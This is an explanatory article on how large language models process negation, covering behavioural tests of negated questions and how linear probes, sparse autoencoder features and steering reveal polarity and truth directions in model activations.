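# Negation inside language models: what probes detect and whether it can correct reasoning errors

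## Negation, denial and how a probe reads a language model

Negation turns a statement into one with the opposite truth value. English mostly expresses it with the word "not". Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, handle negation unreliably. For example, a model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may answer "Madrid", which is the right answer to the question without "not".

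Researchers cannot tell from the answer alone where the processing went wrong. The model may have failed to represent the "not", or it may have represented the word, and even computed what follows from it, but still given the familiar answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers examine the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence. Their most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label such as "negated" or "true" from those numbers. Training the probe does not change the model.

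### The failure in early models

Researchers first documented the problem by examining only models' outputs. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) took fill-in-the-blank questions from an existing test of factual recall, inserted "not" or a similar word by hand, and compared each model's predictions before and after. (The "probes" in the title are test questions, not classifiers.) The large version of BERT, a model that learns by filling in blanks, completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", giving it a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. On the largest group of about 20,000 facts, BERT's top prediction stayed the same after negation in 45% of cases, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, an older model.

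Negating a question also hardly changed the overall ranking of candidate words. One reviewer suspected that any two similar questions would produce similar rankings, so Kassner and Schütze compared pairs of affirmative questions with different answers, such as one about Einstein's birthplace and one about Newton's. The rankings for these pairs were generally less alike than those for a question and its negation.

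"Fly" is a wrong completion of "Birds cannot ___", although the fill-in-the-blank test is somewhat harsh, because the model cannot decline to answer and countless other completions would be correct. Kassner and Schütze's second experiment tested more directly what a network can represent. They trained BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, in the form "x is good" or "x is not good". The model reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had trained on but only about 20% of new ones. After further training on explicit true/false labels, it classified every unseen sentence correctly. So the network could learn the distinction, at least in this toy language, but learning to fill in blanks had not been enough.

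In *What BERT is not* (2019), Ettinger reached a similar conclusion using materials from psycholinguistics, but advised caution because the test sets were so small. Larger models did not immediately solve the problem. In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo family on prompts such as "An expectorant isn't a type of", and the smallest model produced the fewest completions that the negation ruled out. Most models scored below chance on tests of inference under negation, and only those with extra training to follow instructions scored above it.

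A model can also answer a negated question wrongly because it doesn't know the fact. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) therefore reserves the term "negation blindness" for failures on negated questions where the model understands the affirmative version. Recent models still fail under this stricter definition. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Madrid example, reports that models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer the original question correctly but repeat that answer when the question is negated in 37 to 71% of cases.

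### What "not" does to a sentence

Classical logic assumes that every statement is either true or false and never both. Negation swaps the two values, so "not P" is true exactly when P is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) points out that no other function from one truth value to another expresses this opposition. The alternatives leave the value unchanged, always return "true", or always return "false". In classical logic, negating a statement twice restores its original value.

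Removing the negation from "Paris is not in France" leaves its core statement, "Paris is in France". A sentence's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Polarity is independent of truth, so a negated sentence can be true, as "Paris is not in Australia" is.

A negative prefix often differs in meaning from the word "not". "Chris is happy" and "Chris is unhappy" cannot both be true, but both are false if Chris is in a middling mood, so "not unhappy" does not mean "happy". Logicians call such a pair contraries. "Chris is happy" and "Chris is not happy", taken literally, are contradictories, which means that one must be true and the other false. A researcher who labelled "unhappy" sentences by flipping the truth value of the "happy" ones would therefore get some labels wrong. Even where the two forms of negation mean the same thing, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference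 over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether a prefix or "not" was used.

Sentences with "not" can also be ambiguous. "All the boys didn't leave" may mean that none left or that some stayed. Statements about which country a city is in avoid both problems, so they are convenient for experiments on truth.

Denial is the act of rejecting a statement. The encyclopedia warns against confusing it with negation, since each can occur without the other. Someone who says "If the museum is not open, we will go to the park" uses a negation but denies nothing. Someone who answers "No" to "Is Madrid in France?" denies a statement that contains no "not". A person can also deny a negated statement, for example by replying "That's false" to "Paris is not in France".

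Philosophers disagree about how closely negation and denial are related. In *Negation, denial and falsity*, Hewitt (2021) describes as orthodox the view of Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach that to deny P is to assert "not P". They argue that a speaker who asserts "if P, then Q" does not thereby assert P, yet P must mean the same there as it does on its own, or nobody could reason from the conditional. The same holds for "not P" in "if not P, then Q". If "not" signalled rejection, the speaker would be rejecting P rather than only supposing that it is false. Frege and Geach conclude that negation is part of a sentence's content. They add that a language that can already express "not P" needs no separate act of denial.

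Hewitt accepts the argument about conditionals but resists the appeal to economy. He objects that defining denial through negation leaves both negation and falsity unexplained, whereas one might expect falsity to relate to denial roughly as truth relates to assertion. The definition also fails for dialetheists, philosophers who hold that some contradictions are true. If P and "not P" are both true, they should assert "not P" but should not deny P.

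Experiments on language models don't need to settle that dispute. Even if denying P and asserting "not P" express the same commitment, a model must interpret a "not" in its input and generate a "No" in its reply, and doing one correctly doesn't guarantee doing the other correctly.

### Where a probe looks

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model whose vectors have 4,096 entries and pass through 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final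 token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

Each attention head and MLP computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a shared communication channel between the parts of the network. At any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token.

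The choice of token matters because in models of this type, unlike in BERT, a token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "The city of Paris is not in France.", the activation at "Paris" can't reflect the "not", which comes later. The activation at the closing full stop can carry information from the whole sentence, and Poulis and colleagues take their readings there.

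### Building a linear probe

Their simplest dataset contains 1,594 affirmative sentences about cities, half of them true, and a negated version of each. A sentence and its negated version form a minimal pair because they differ only in the word "not". Two such pairs show how the labels work.

| Sentence | Polarity | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | affirmative | true |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | negated | false |
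| The city of Paris is in Australia. | affirmative | false |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | negated | true |

All four kinds of sentence are necessary. If an experimenter used only true statements and their negations (the top two rows), every affirmative sentence would be true and every negated one false. A probe could then classify every sentence correctly by detecting only the word "not". When all four kinds appear in equal numbers, the presence of "not" doesn't predict whether a sentence is true.

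The experimenter runs each sentence through the model, saves the activation h at the final token in one chosen layer, and labels it 1 if the sentence is true or 0 if it is false. For a probe of polarity, the labels would be 1 for negated and 0 for affirmative. Poulis and colleagues trained on 70% of each set and tested on the rest, which for the city sentences meant 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. They also subtracted the average training activation from every h, which centres the data at zero.

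The probe itself is a single vector w with as many entries as h. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives one number, w·h, which is positive when h points broadly the same way as w and negative when it points the other way. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts that number into a probability:

p = σ(w·h)

When w·h is 0, p is 0.5; when it is 2, p is about 0.88; and when it is −2, p is about 0.12. Training, which here takes 1,000 steps, adjusts w to reduce the penalty on the training sentences. The penalty is −log p for a sentence with label 1 and −log(1 − p) for one with label 0, so it is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The trained w is a direction in activation space. When the labels are true and false, Poulis and colleagues call it the truth direction of that layer. They repeat the procedure at every layer because no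 single layer was best for every task.

The probe needs to be tested on the held-back sentences because, with 4,096 adjustable numbers and only 1,116 training examples, it can usually fit the training labels even if they were assigned at random. Only a good score on new sentences indicates that the activations carry the information in a regular form. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the information may be at another token or in a form that no single direction captures. Poulis and colleagues say they cannot exclude either possibility.

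They report scores as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose three true sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

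An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, which it could hardly do without a strong signal. Poulis and colleagues found this with their probe for affirmative city sentences. It was almost perfect on those sentences from layer 4 onwards, but at layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on the negated sentences was close to 0, because it scored true ones as false and false ones as true.

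### From reading to changing

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so to find out what an answer depends on, researchers have to alter the computation and watch the output. Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. For instance, researchers can put an activation from "What is the capital of Spain?" into the run on the negated question and see whether the answer changes. Ablation disables a component or removes its contribution to see what depended on it. Steering adds or subtracts a vector from the model's activations during a run to change the output.

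These tools let us divide the Madrid error into four questions. The first is whether a probe can detect from the activations that a sentence is negated. This is the least demanding, since the word "not" is in the input and even a simple word search would find it. The second is whether a probe can read the effect of negation on truth. To do this, it must rank true sentences above false ones whether or not they are negated, which requires combining the fact with the "not".

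A probe can find a direction that separates true from false sentences almost perfectly, even if the model doesn't use that direction to produce its answer. Testing whether the model uses it therefore requires an intervention. A further question is whether changing the activations, components or training can correct errors. An intervention that stops the model from answering "Madrid" to the negated question is of little use if the model then gives an answer that isn't a city, or no longer answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain.

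## Detecting that a sentence is negated

Polarity is the easiest property to probe for. A probe that reads the activation at the word "not" will almost inevitably detect it, because the probe only has to recognise that word's vector. Probing a later token, such as the end of the negated phrase or the full stop, is more informative. That token is the same in both sentences of a minimal pair, so any difference in its activation must come from earlier in the sentence.

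Even then, a probe can score well on a badly designed test using only word counts. Suppose we want to detect whether a sentence negates the claim that the museum is open.

| Sentence | Negates "the museum is open"? | Words | Occurrences of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is open. | no | 4 | 0 |
| The museum is not open. | yes | 5 | 1 |
| The museum is indeed open. | no | 5 | 0 |
| The museum that is not in Paris is open. | no | 9 | 1 |

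If the test contained only sentences like the first two, a probe could score perfectly by responding to sentence length. Adding "indeed" to the affirmative sentence removes that cue, because both versions then have five words. A probe that counts occurrences of "not" would still pass these cases and fail only on the last sentence.

### Reading "not" at the end of the phrase

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, paired negated prompts with affirmative ones that have "indeed" in place of "not". For example, the model has to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". The general form is "X that is not Y is", where X is a category and Y is the property that the prompt excludes. The researchers wrote 81 questions by hand and used GPT-4 to bring the total to 162, checking that no combination of X and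 Y occurred twice. They put each question into four templates, including "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:", which gave them 648 pairs.

They ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and saved each layer's activation at the last token of Y (the end of "amphibian" in the example). They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each activation to two numbers. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, without using the labels, so polarity can show up in the first two directions only if it is one of the largest differences between the activations. In a plot from layer 11 of Llama, a single line could separate most of the negated prompts from the affirmative ones.

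Within this two-dimensional space, Zhou and colleagues fitted a linear discriminant. This method looks for the direction that puts the averages of the two groups far apart relative to the scatter within each group. If m₋ and m₊ are the averages of the negated and affirmative points, and S is the covariance matrix that describes the scatter, the direction is

w = S⁻¹(m₋ − m₊)

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the points within each group vary a lot. Because it uses only two numbers per prompt, the discriminant is far less able to memorise its training examples than a probe with 4,096 parameters.

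The researchers kept the direction that worked best on the training data, projected every layer's activations onto it, and fitted a new discriminant to each layer's projections. They scored the layers by 10-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. Accuracy was close to perfect by layer 4 of Llama's 32 layers.

Because each question appears in four templates, a phrase in the test set may also have appeared in training. This should matter little, since every phrase occurs equally often in negated and affirmative prompts, so recognising a phrase such as "amphibian" doesn't help the probe predict the label. A bigger limitation is that only the affirmative prompts contain "indeed", and the probe may partly be detecting that word.

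Either way, the result shows that information about the earlier word has reached the end of Y within a few layers, but not that the model has combined "not" with Y. If the activation were simply a vector for "amphibian" plus a vector for "not", the discriminant would separate the prompts just as well. But such a sum wouldn't determine the answer, because "not" can apply to any concept, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so by itself it favours no particular animal. Their later experiments trace the combination to attention in the middle layers, while *How Language Models Compute Negation* finds that Gemma-3 and Qwen3 first merge negation into the words that express the relation.

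Probes also detect polarity in other languages. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied six models as they translated short sentences from English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they trained a probe on 150 minimal pairs and tested it on 100 others with different predicates, so the probe couldn't rely on having seen a particular verb. In the middle layers, probes predicted polarity perfectly at the negated verb and at the final token.

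A probe trained on one language also worked well on most of the others. The probe can't just be recognising the English word, because French puts "ne" and "pas" on either side of the verb and Vietnamese puts "không" in front of it. It can't be relying on length alone either, because although the negated sentences are slightly longer than their partners, the sentences vary in length anyway. The Chinese results at the verb are less informative, because the software sometimes merges the negation and the verb into one token, and the probe is then reading the negation word itself.

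### Does the model mark what the negation applies to?

The sentence about the museum outside Paris contains "not" but doesn't deny that the museum is open. In linguistics, the scope of a negation is the part of the sentence whose truth value it reverses. A model that detects "not" but misses its scope could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a longer sentence.

Researchers first looked for scope in BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) collected 40,000 sentences containing one "not" and 40,000 containing none. They picked a random token from each sentence, then trained a small neural network to predict from that token's activation whether the sentence contained "not". They excluded "not" itself, the pieces of contractions such as "don't", and auxiliary verbs such as "did", because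 these would reveal the answer. In "She didn't leave", only "She" and "leave" were eligible.

The networks were right 72 to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues reported near-perfect scores, but this task was harder because the sentences came from ordinary text and the random token could be far from "not".

Kletz and colleagues tested for scope with sentences such as "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave", where the negation covers "know anyone here" but not "I must leave". Tokens inside the scope tend to be closer to "not", and accuracy fell with distance, so they compared only tokens that were equally far away. Accuracy was on average 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points higher for tokens inside the scope, a small but statistically significant difference.

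They also tested for a grammatical effect of negation. "Sam didn't find any books" is grammatical, but "Sam found any books" is not. The researchers hid words such as "any" and "some" and trained networks to predict from another token which kind of word they had hidden. In sentences where "not" permitted "any", the networks again predicted better from tokens inside the scope, by 1.4 to 8.7 points, but this advantage extended to words before "not", where "any" is normally ungrammatical.

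A control experiment then suggested a simpler explanation for the first result. Kletz and colleagues trained the same kind of network on RoBERTa-large to detect "house", "often", "big" or "wrote" instead of "not". These words have no negation scope, yet tokens in the same clause as the word still gave better predictions than tokens outside it. The advantage was 4.7 points for "house", 5.5 for "often", 3.3 for "wrote" and 1.1 for "big", compared with 2.6 for "not" in the same model. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers defined negation scope as only part of the clause. Still, they conclude that the models may just track clause boundaries, which often coincide with the scope of a negation. Testing this would require sentences in which the two differ.

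More recent models can identify the scope of a negation to some extent, but their success depends heavily on the answer format. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) gave GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B ten worked examples, followed by a new sentence with the negation word marked. Qwen3-4B was right 76% of the time when asked to copy out the words in the scope and 70% when asked to put brackets around them. Its accuracy dropped to 33% when it had to give only the last word of the scope, although a model that can copy out the whole phrase should be able to name its last word. Neither model got any sentence right when asked to mark each token with 0 or 1.

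Yanaka and Yamamoto also tested whether a single vector could replace the worked examples. They extracted vectors from the models' activations while the examples were in the prompt, then inserted them into runs without examples. On sentences that a model had got right with the examples, the best vectors restored 80 to 90% accuracy at finding the negation word but only 0 to 50% at finding its scope. They note that any task of extracting several tokens may be hard to convey with a single vector, so the low scope results don't prove that the activations lack information about scope.

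### One feature for negation or many?

A probe trained on "not" can't show whether a model represents "never", "fail" and "unhappy" in the same way. The model might use one direction for all of them, or it might have a separate direction for each word. To investigate this, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation h as a sum:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one learned feature, each z is the strength of that feature in the current activation, and b is a constant. For any token, nearly all the z values are zero. One autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 features, of which around 50 are active at a time. Researchers can look up which words activate a feature and guess what it represents.

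These guesses need checking. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, displays labels written by other language models. One feature in layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B is labelled "not, no, never, cannot", which simply lists words. A feature in layer 12 of the smaller Gemma-2B-IT has the broader label "mentions of denial or negation", but most of the tokens that Neuronpedia lists it as promoting are spellings of "not". The same problem arises with other kinds of feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined 40 candidate reasoning features in Gemma-2-2B and judged none of them genuine. Most responded to things such as formal sentence structure or specialist vocabulary.

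*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, makes the broadest claim for a general negation feature. They wrote their test sentences with invented words so that the model couldn't rely on facts it already knew, such as that penguins can't fly. In layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B, they found a small set of features that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". They report that manipulating these features inverted the model's "logical state", and that ablating features in early layers weakened later representations by about 40%. From this they conclude that the features act as general operators and don't merely detect particular words.

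Invented nouns and verbs rule out factual knowledge as an explanation, but the negation words were real. A feature could respond to all of them because the model had learned to group them, without performing a logical operation. The inversion experiment is therefore the more important evidence. The abstract does not report the experiment's success rate or how strongly the features responded to each word, so it is hard to judge how general the features are. A feature that treated "un-" exactly like "not" would also probably not track truth correctly, since "unhappy" and "not happy" differ in meaning.

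Tariq and colleagues found nothing comparable in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model. Its accuracy on artificial logic tasks was close to random, and it seemed to rely on which words were present, regardless of how they were arranged. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) also found that the model handled negation poorly: by a strict measure, the familiar fact overrode the negation in every prompt about capital cities and in 60% of those about abilities. Gemma-2-27B differs from GPT-2 Small in both size and training, so the comparison can't show which one explains the different results.

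Nguyen and colleagues selected one feature from each of three models by testing which could best add or remove negation in translations from English. The feature from Gemma-3-4B is mostly active on negation words, and the one from Llama-3.1-8B is mostly active on other tokens in negated sentences, such as the verb or the full stop. The feature from Qwen3.5-9B is active on both. Steering with the Gemma or Qwen feature reversed the polarity of at least 91% of translations from each of the four languages, but the Llama feature removed negation from only 57% of Vietnamese sentences. So one feature can be enough to control negation across languages, though the experiment doesn't show that it is the only one involved.

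These results don't confirm the claim about "un-" and "fail". In some translations from Chinese, a model wrote "unwilling" where the original had a separate word for "not", and steering could change this to "want". Across the six models, steering produced this kind of reversal in 30 of 44 cases. But the researchers steered the models on the Chinese sentence, which contained an explicit negation, so the experiment doesn't test how the models read an English prefix. Nguyen and colleagues leave prefixes and words like "fail" for future work.

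Different explicit negations seem to have a similar effect on the model's activations by the time it is about to answer. Yoon and colleagues negated questions with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" and measured how each negation changed the activation at the final token. In layer 22 of Gemma 3-12B, the average cosine similarity between these changes and their mean was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. However, cosine similarity can overstate agreement in this model. When Nguyen and colleagues compared its negation directions for different languages, the average similarity was 0.965, but it fell to 0.673 when they removed a single unusually large entry from the vectors. Removing that entry hardly affected steering, so most of the similarity above 0.673 was unrelated to negation.

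## Detecting whether a negated statement is true

A polarity probe can't distinguish a true negated sentence, such as "Paris is not in Australia", from a false one, such as "Paris is not in France". To rank the true one higher, a probe needs something in the activation that depends jointly on the core statement and the negation.

A linear probe can't classify both affirmative and negated statements correctly if the activation only encodes the core statement's truth and the sentence's polarity separately. Suppose the activation at the full stop were the sum of one vector for the core statement's truth and another for polarity. The probe's score would then also be a sum, for example plus or minus 3 points depending on whether the core statement is true, and plus or minus 1 point depending on whether the sentence is affirmative.

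| Sentence | Core statement | Polarity | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +3 | +1 | 4 | yes |
| Paris is not in France. | +3 | −1 | 2 | no |
| Paris is in Australia. | −3 | +1 | −2 | no |
| Paris is not in Australia. | −3 | −1 | −4 | yes |

One true sentence gets the highest score and the other gets the lowest. A true sentence therefore outscores a false one in two of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. Changing the number of points doesn't help, because the two true sentences always have opposite scores, and so do the two false ones. A linear probe can succeed on all four kinds of sentence only if the network has already combined the core statement with the negation and added the result to the activation.

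### Probes trained without negated sentences

Early truth probes were not tested on negated statements. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on activations from affirmative statements, and it classified other affirmative statements accurately. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (preprint 2023, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tried the same kind of probe on negated statements, and it failed. According to Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not outside them.

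In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated. They studied the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compiled the city sentences that Poulis and colleagues later reused and a second set about Spanish vocabulary. Both sets include negated sentences, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'".

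"The Geometry of Truth" used patching to decide which token to read. The prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The paper ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from that run into the original run, one at a time. Copying the activations over the statement's last word and full stop was one of the changes that pushed the model towards "TRUE", so later studies also take their readings there.

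A probe could also mistake likely text for true text. For the affirmative city sentences, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the sentence. For the negated ones, the correlation is −0.63, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", the same error as in the Madrid example. Negated sentences are therefore useful for testing whether a probe detects truth or likelihood. Marks and Tegmark's probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sentences where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

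Adding the negated city sentences to the training set made truth probes more accurate on other datasets. Most of the gain was on the negated Spanish sentences, so what the probe had learned about "not" carried over to a topic absent from its training set. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, one of Marks and Tegmark's probes did poorly even though it was trained on both affirmative and negated sentences, and they could not explain why.

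### Pushing along the truth direction

That probe, which they call a mass-mean probe, takes the average activation of the true sentences and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

w = m_true − m_false

Marks and Tegmark used such directions for steering. They gave the model Spanish vocabulary statements, again after two examples labelled TRUE or FALSE, and added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement or subtracted it from those of a true one. They measured how far this shifted the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", as a fraction of the normal gap between true and false statements. Suppose this difference is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and steering raises it to 0.42 for the false ones. That is a shift of 1.02 out of a gap of 1.2, so the score is 0.85.

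In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction computed from both affirmative and negated city sentences scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction from affirmative sentences alone scored 0.77 and 0.90. Directions found by logistic regression, the method used for Poulis and colleagues' probe, classified the Spanish statements about as accurately but had much weaker effects, scoring 0.33 and 0.52 when both kinds of sentence were used.

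These interventions show that the direction can affect the model's verdict on a statement. But they used only affirmative statements, so they don't show how steering would affect the verdict on "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". Another reason for caution is that the direction for likely text, a poor truth detector, still scored 0.70 for turning false statements into true ones in the 13-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the true affirmative Spanish sentences are also the likely ones.

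### Two directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark showed that training a probe on both affirmative and negated sentences helps, but did not establish why training on affirmative sentences alone fails. The model might have one truth direction for affirmative sentences and an unrelated one for negated sentences, or it might have a single direction that cannot be found from affirmative sentences alone.

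Bürger and colleagues propose that each activation contains two truth signals. They write τ = 1 for a true sentence and τ = −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an affirmative sentence and p = −1 for a negated one. Their model of the activation a is

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation of all sentences with the same topic and polarity. t_G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true for both polarities. t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Its sign depends on p, so it points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

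Some papers call t_P the polarity direction, which is misleading. Negated sentences have their own average μ, which includes whatever merely marks a sentence as negated. A detector for the word "not" would give "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" the same score, but t_P scores the first, which is false, higher than the second, which is true.

The two vectors are easy to calculate when all four kinds of sentence are equally common. Under the formula, subtracting the average activation of false affirmative sentences from that of true ones and halving the result gives t_G + t_P. The same calculation for negated sentences gives t_G − t_P. The general direction t_G is the average of these two results, and t_P is half their difference. Bürger and colleagues obtain both vectors by least squares, choosing the ones that bring the formula as close as possible to the measured activations.

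They used six topics: cities, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors' home countries and general science. Each topic had a set of affirmative sentences and a set of their negations. They mainly studied LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, reading the last token at layer 12, the layer where true and false sentences differed most relative to the scatter within each group.

The directions t_G and t_P were fitted on five topics and tested on the sixth. The AUROC of t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences, while that of t_P was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones. Results were similar in five other models, the largest of which was Gemma-2-27B.

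The least-squares fit allowed only these two directions, so Bürger and colleagues also checked how many there are. They averaged the true and false activations separately within each set, which removes most differences unrelated to truth, and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. The two leading components explained over 60% of the remaining variance and nearly matched t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. In the original activations, the same two components explained only about 10% of the variance, so most of the variation between sentences is unrelated to truth.

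After Bürger and colleagues removed these two directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city sentences, but it didn't work on other topics. A probe trained on a single topic may therefore learn something specific to that topic, so they train on equal numbers of sentences from each topic.

Even a good direction needs a threshold, and the best threshold differs slightly between affirmative and negated sentences. Bürger and colleagues' classifier is designed to adjust for this by combining t_G with a separate direction that detects whether the sentence is negated. In one test, its only errors were about 200 false city sentences that it labelled true, although t_G ranked the true and false sentences perfectly. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it doesn't reflect such errors. On new topics, the classifier was right 93.9% of the time and ordinary logistic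 regression 94.6%, so a standard probe does just as well on sentences of this kind once its training set contains both affirmative and negated sentences.

### When a probe transfers to negated sentences

The formula also explains why a probe trained on affirmative sentences can fail, and when it should succeed. Take a mass-mean probe. In the affirmative sentences, the average true activation is μ + t_G + t_P and the average false one is μ − t_G − t_P. Half the difference is

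w = t_G + t_P

The probe can't separate the two parts of this sum, because in affirmative sentences they always change together.

Now apply w to any sentence, after subtracting μ. Assume for simplicity that t_G and t_P are perpendicular, so that their product is zero. The score is then

w·(a − μ) = τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G + p·t_P) = τ(|t_G|² + p|t_P|²)

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the vectors. For an affirmative sentence, p is 1 and the squared lengths add up, so true sentences always score above false ones. For a negated sentence, p is −1 and the score becomes τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). Whether the probe works now depends on which vector is longer.

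| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | True affirmative | True negated | False negated | Result on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −3 | the probe transfers |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | chance |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 3 | reversed |

When t_P is the shorter vector, the probe still ranks negated sentences correctly, but the gap between true and false is smaller than for affirmative ones. When the lengths are equal, the two contributions cancel and the probe can only guess whether a negated sentence is true. When t_P is longer, every true negated sentence scores below every false one. True affirmative sentences score 5 in both the top and bottom rows, so the probe's performance on affirmative sentences doesn't predict its performance on negated ones.

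Real activations scatter around these values, so the AUROC would be somewhat below 1 in the top row and somewhat above 0 in the bottom one. Without the assumption that the vectors are perpendicular, the scores for affirmative sentences would change, but those for negated sentences would not, because the extra terms cancel. The calculation is exact only for a mass-mean probe. Logistic regression also accounts for the shape of the scatter, so it may give the two vectors different weights.

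By the same reasoning, a probe trained only on negated sentences would find t_G − t_P, which ranks those sentences correctly whichever vector is longer. Poulis and colleagues report nearly perfect scores for such a probe from the early to middle layers on. These scores alone don't show that the network has combined the core statement with the negation, because a probe could achieve them by reading the truth of the core statement and reversing the sign. Showing that the network has combined them requires a probe that succeeds on both affirmative and negated sentences with a single direction.

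### From the core statement to the whole sentence

The factor τ·p in the formula is 1 when the core statement, the sentence without "not", is true and −1 when it is false. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ and p are both −1 and their product is 1. "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so τ is 1, p is −1 and their product is −1. The position of an activation along t_P therefore indicates whether Paris is in the named country, and its position along t_G indicates whether the whole sentence, including "not", is true.

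If t_P is strong in early layers and t_G is stronger in later ones, the activation at the full stop changes from mainly reflecting the truth of the core statement to mainly reflecting the truth of the whole sentence. This change could be the network applying the negation, but that is an inference from the formula. Bürger and colleagues analysed only one layer per model and did not test it.

Measurements across layers fit the formula well. Poulis and colleagues calculated how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the directions are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths in the formula, so we can compare them with the probe's results.

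At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the variance and t_G about 0.1. The formula then gives true negated sentences a score proportional to 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28, so an affirmative-trained probe should rank them below false ones. This matches the probe's AUROC, which was near 0 on negated sentences from layer 4 to layer 10. At layer 12, each direction explained about 0.33 of the variance, which corresponds to the middle row of the table. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. The affirmative-trained probe began to work well on negated sentences in the middle layers.

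Layer 12 is also the layer Bürger and colleagues chose for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of this model. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the pair of equally important directions as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

They describe the early signal as sentence polarity, but polarity alone can't explain the reversed scores. They trained their probe only on affirmative sentences, so it couldn't learn to tell affirmative sentences from negated ones. Even if it had detected polarity, its AUROC on the negated sentences would have been about 0.5.

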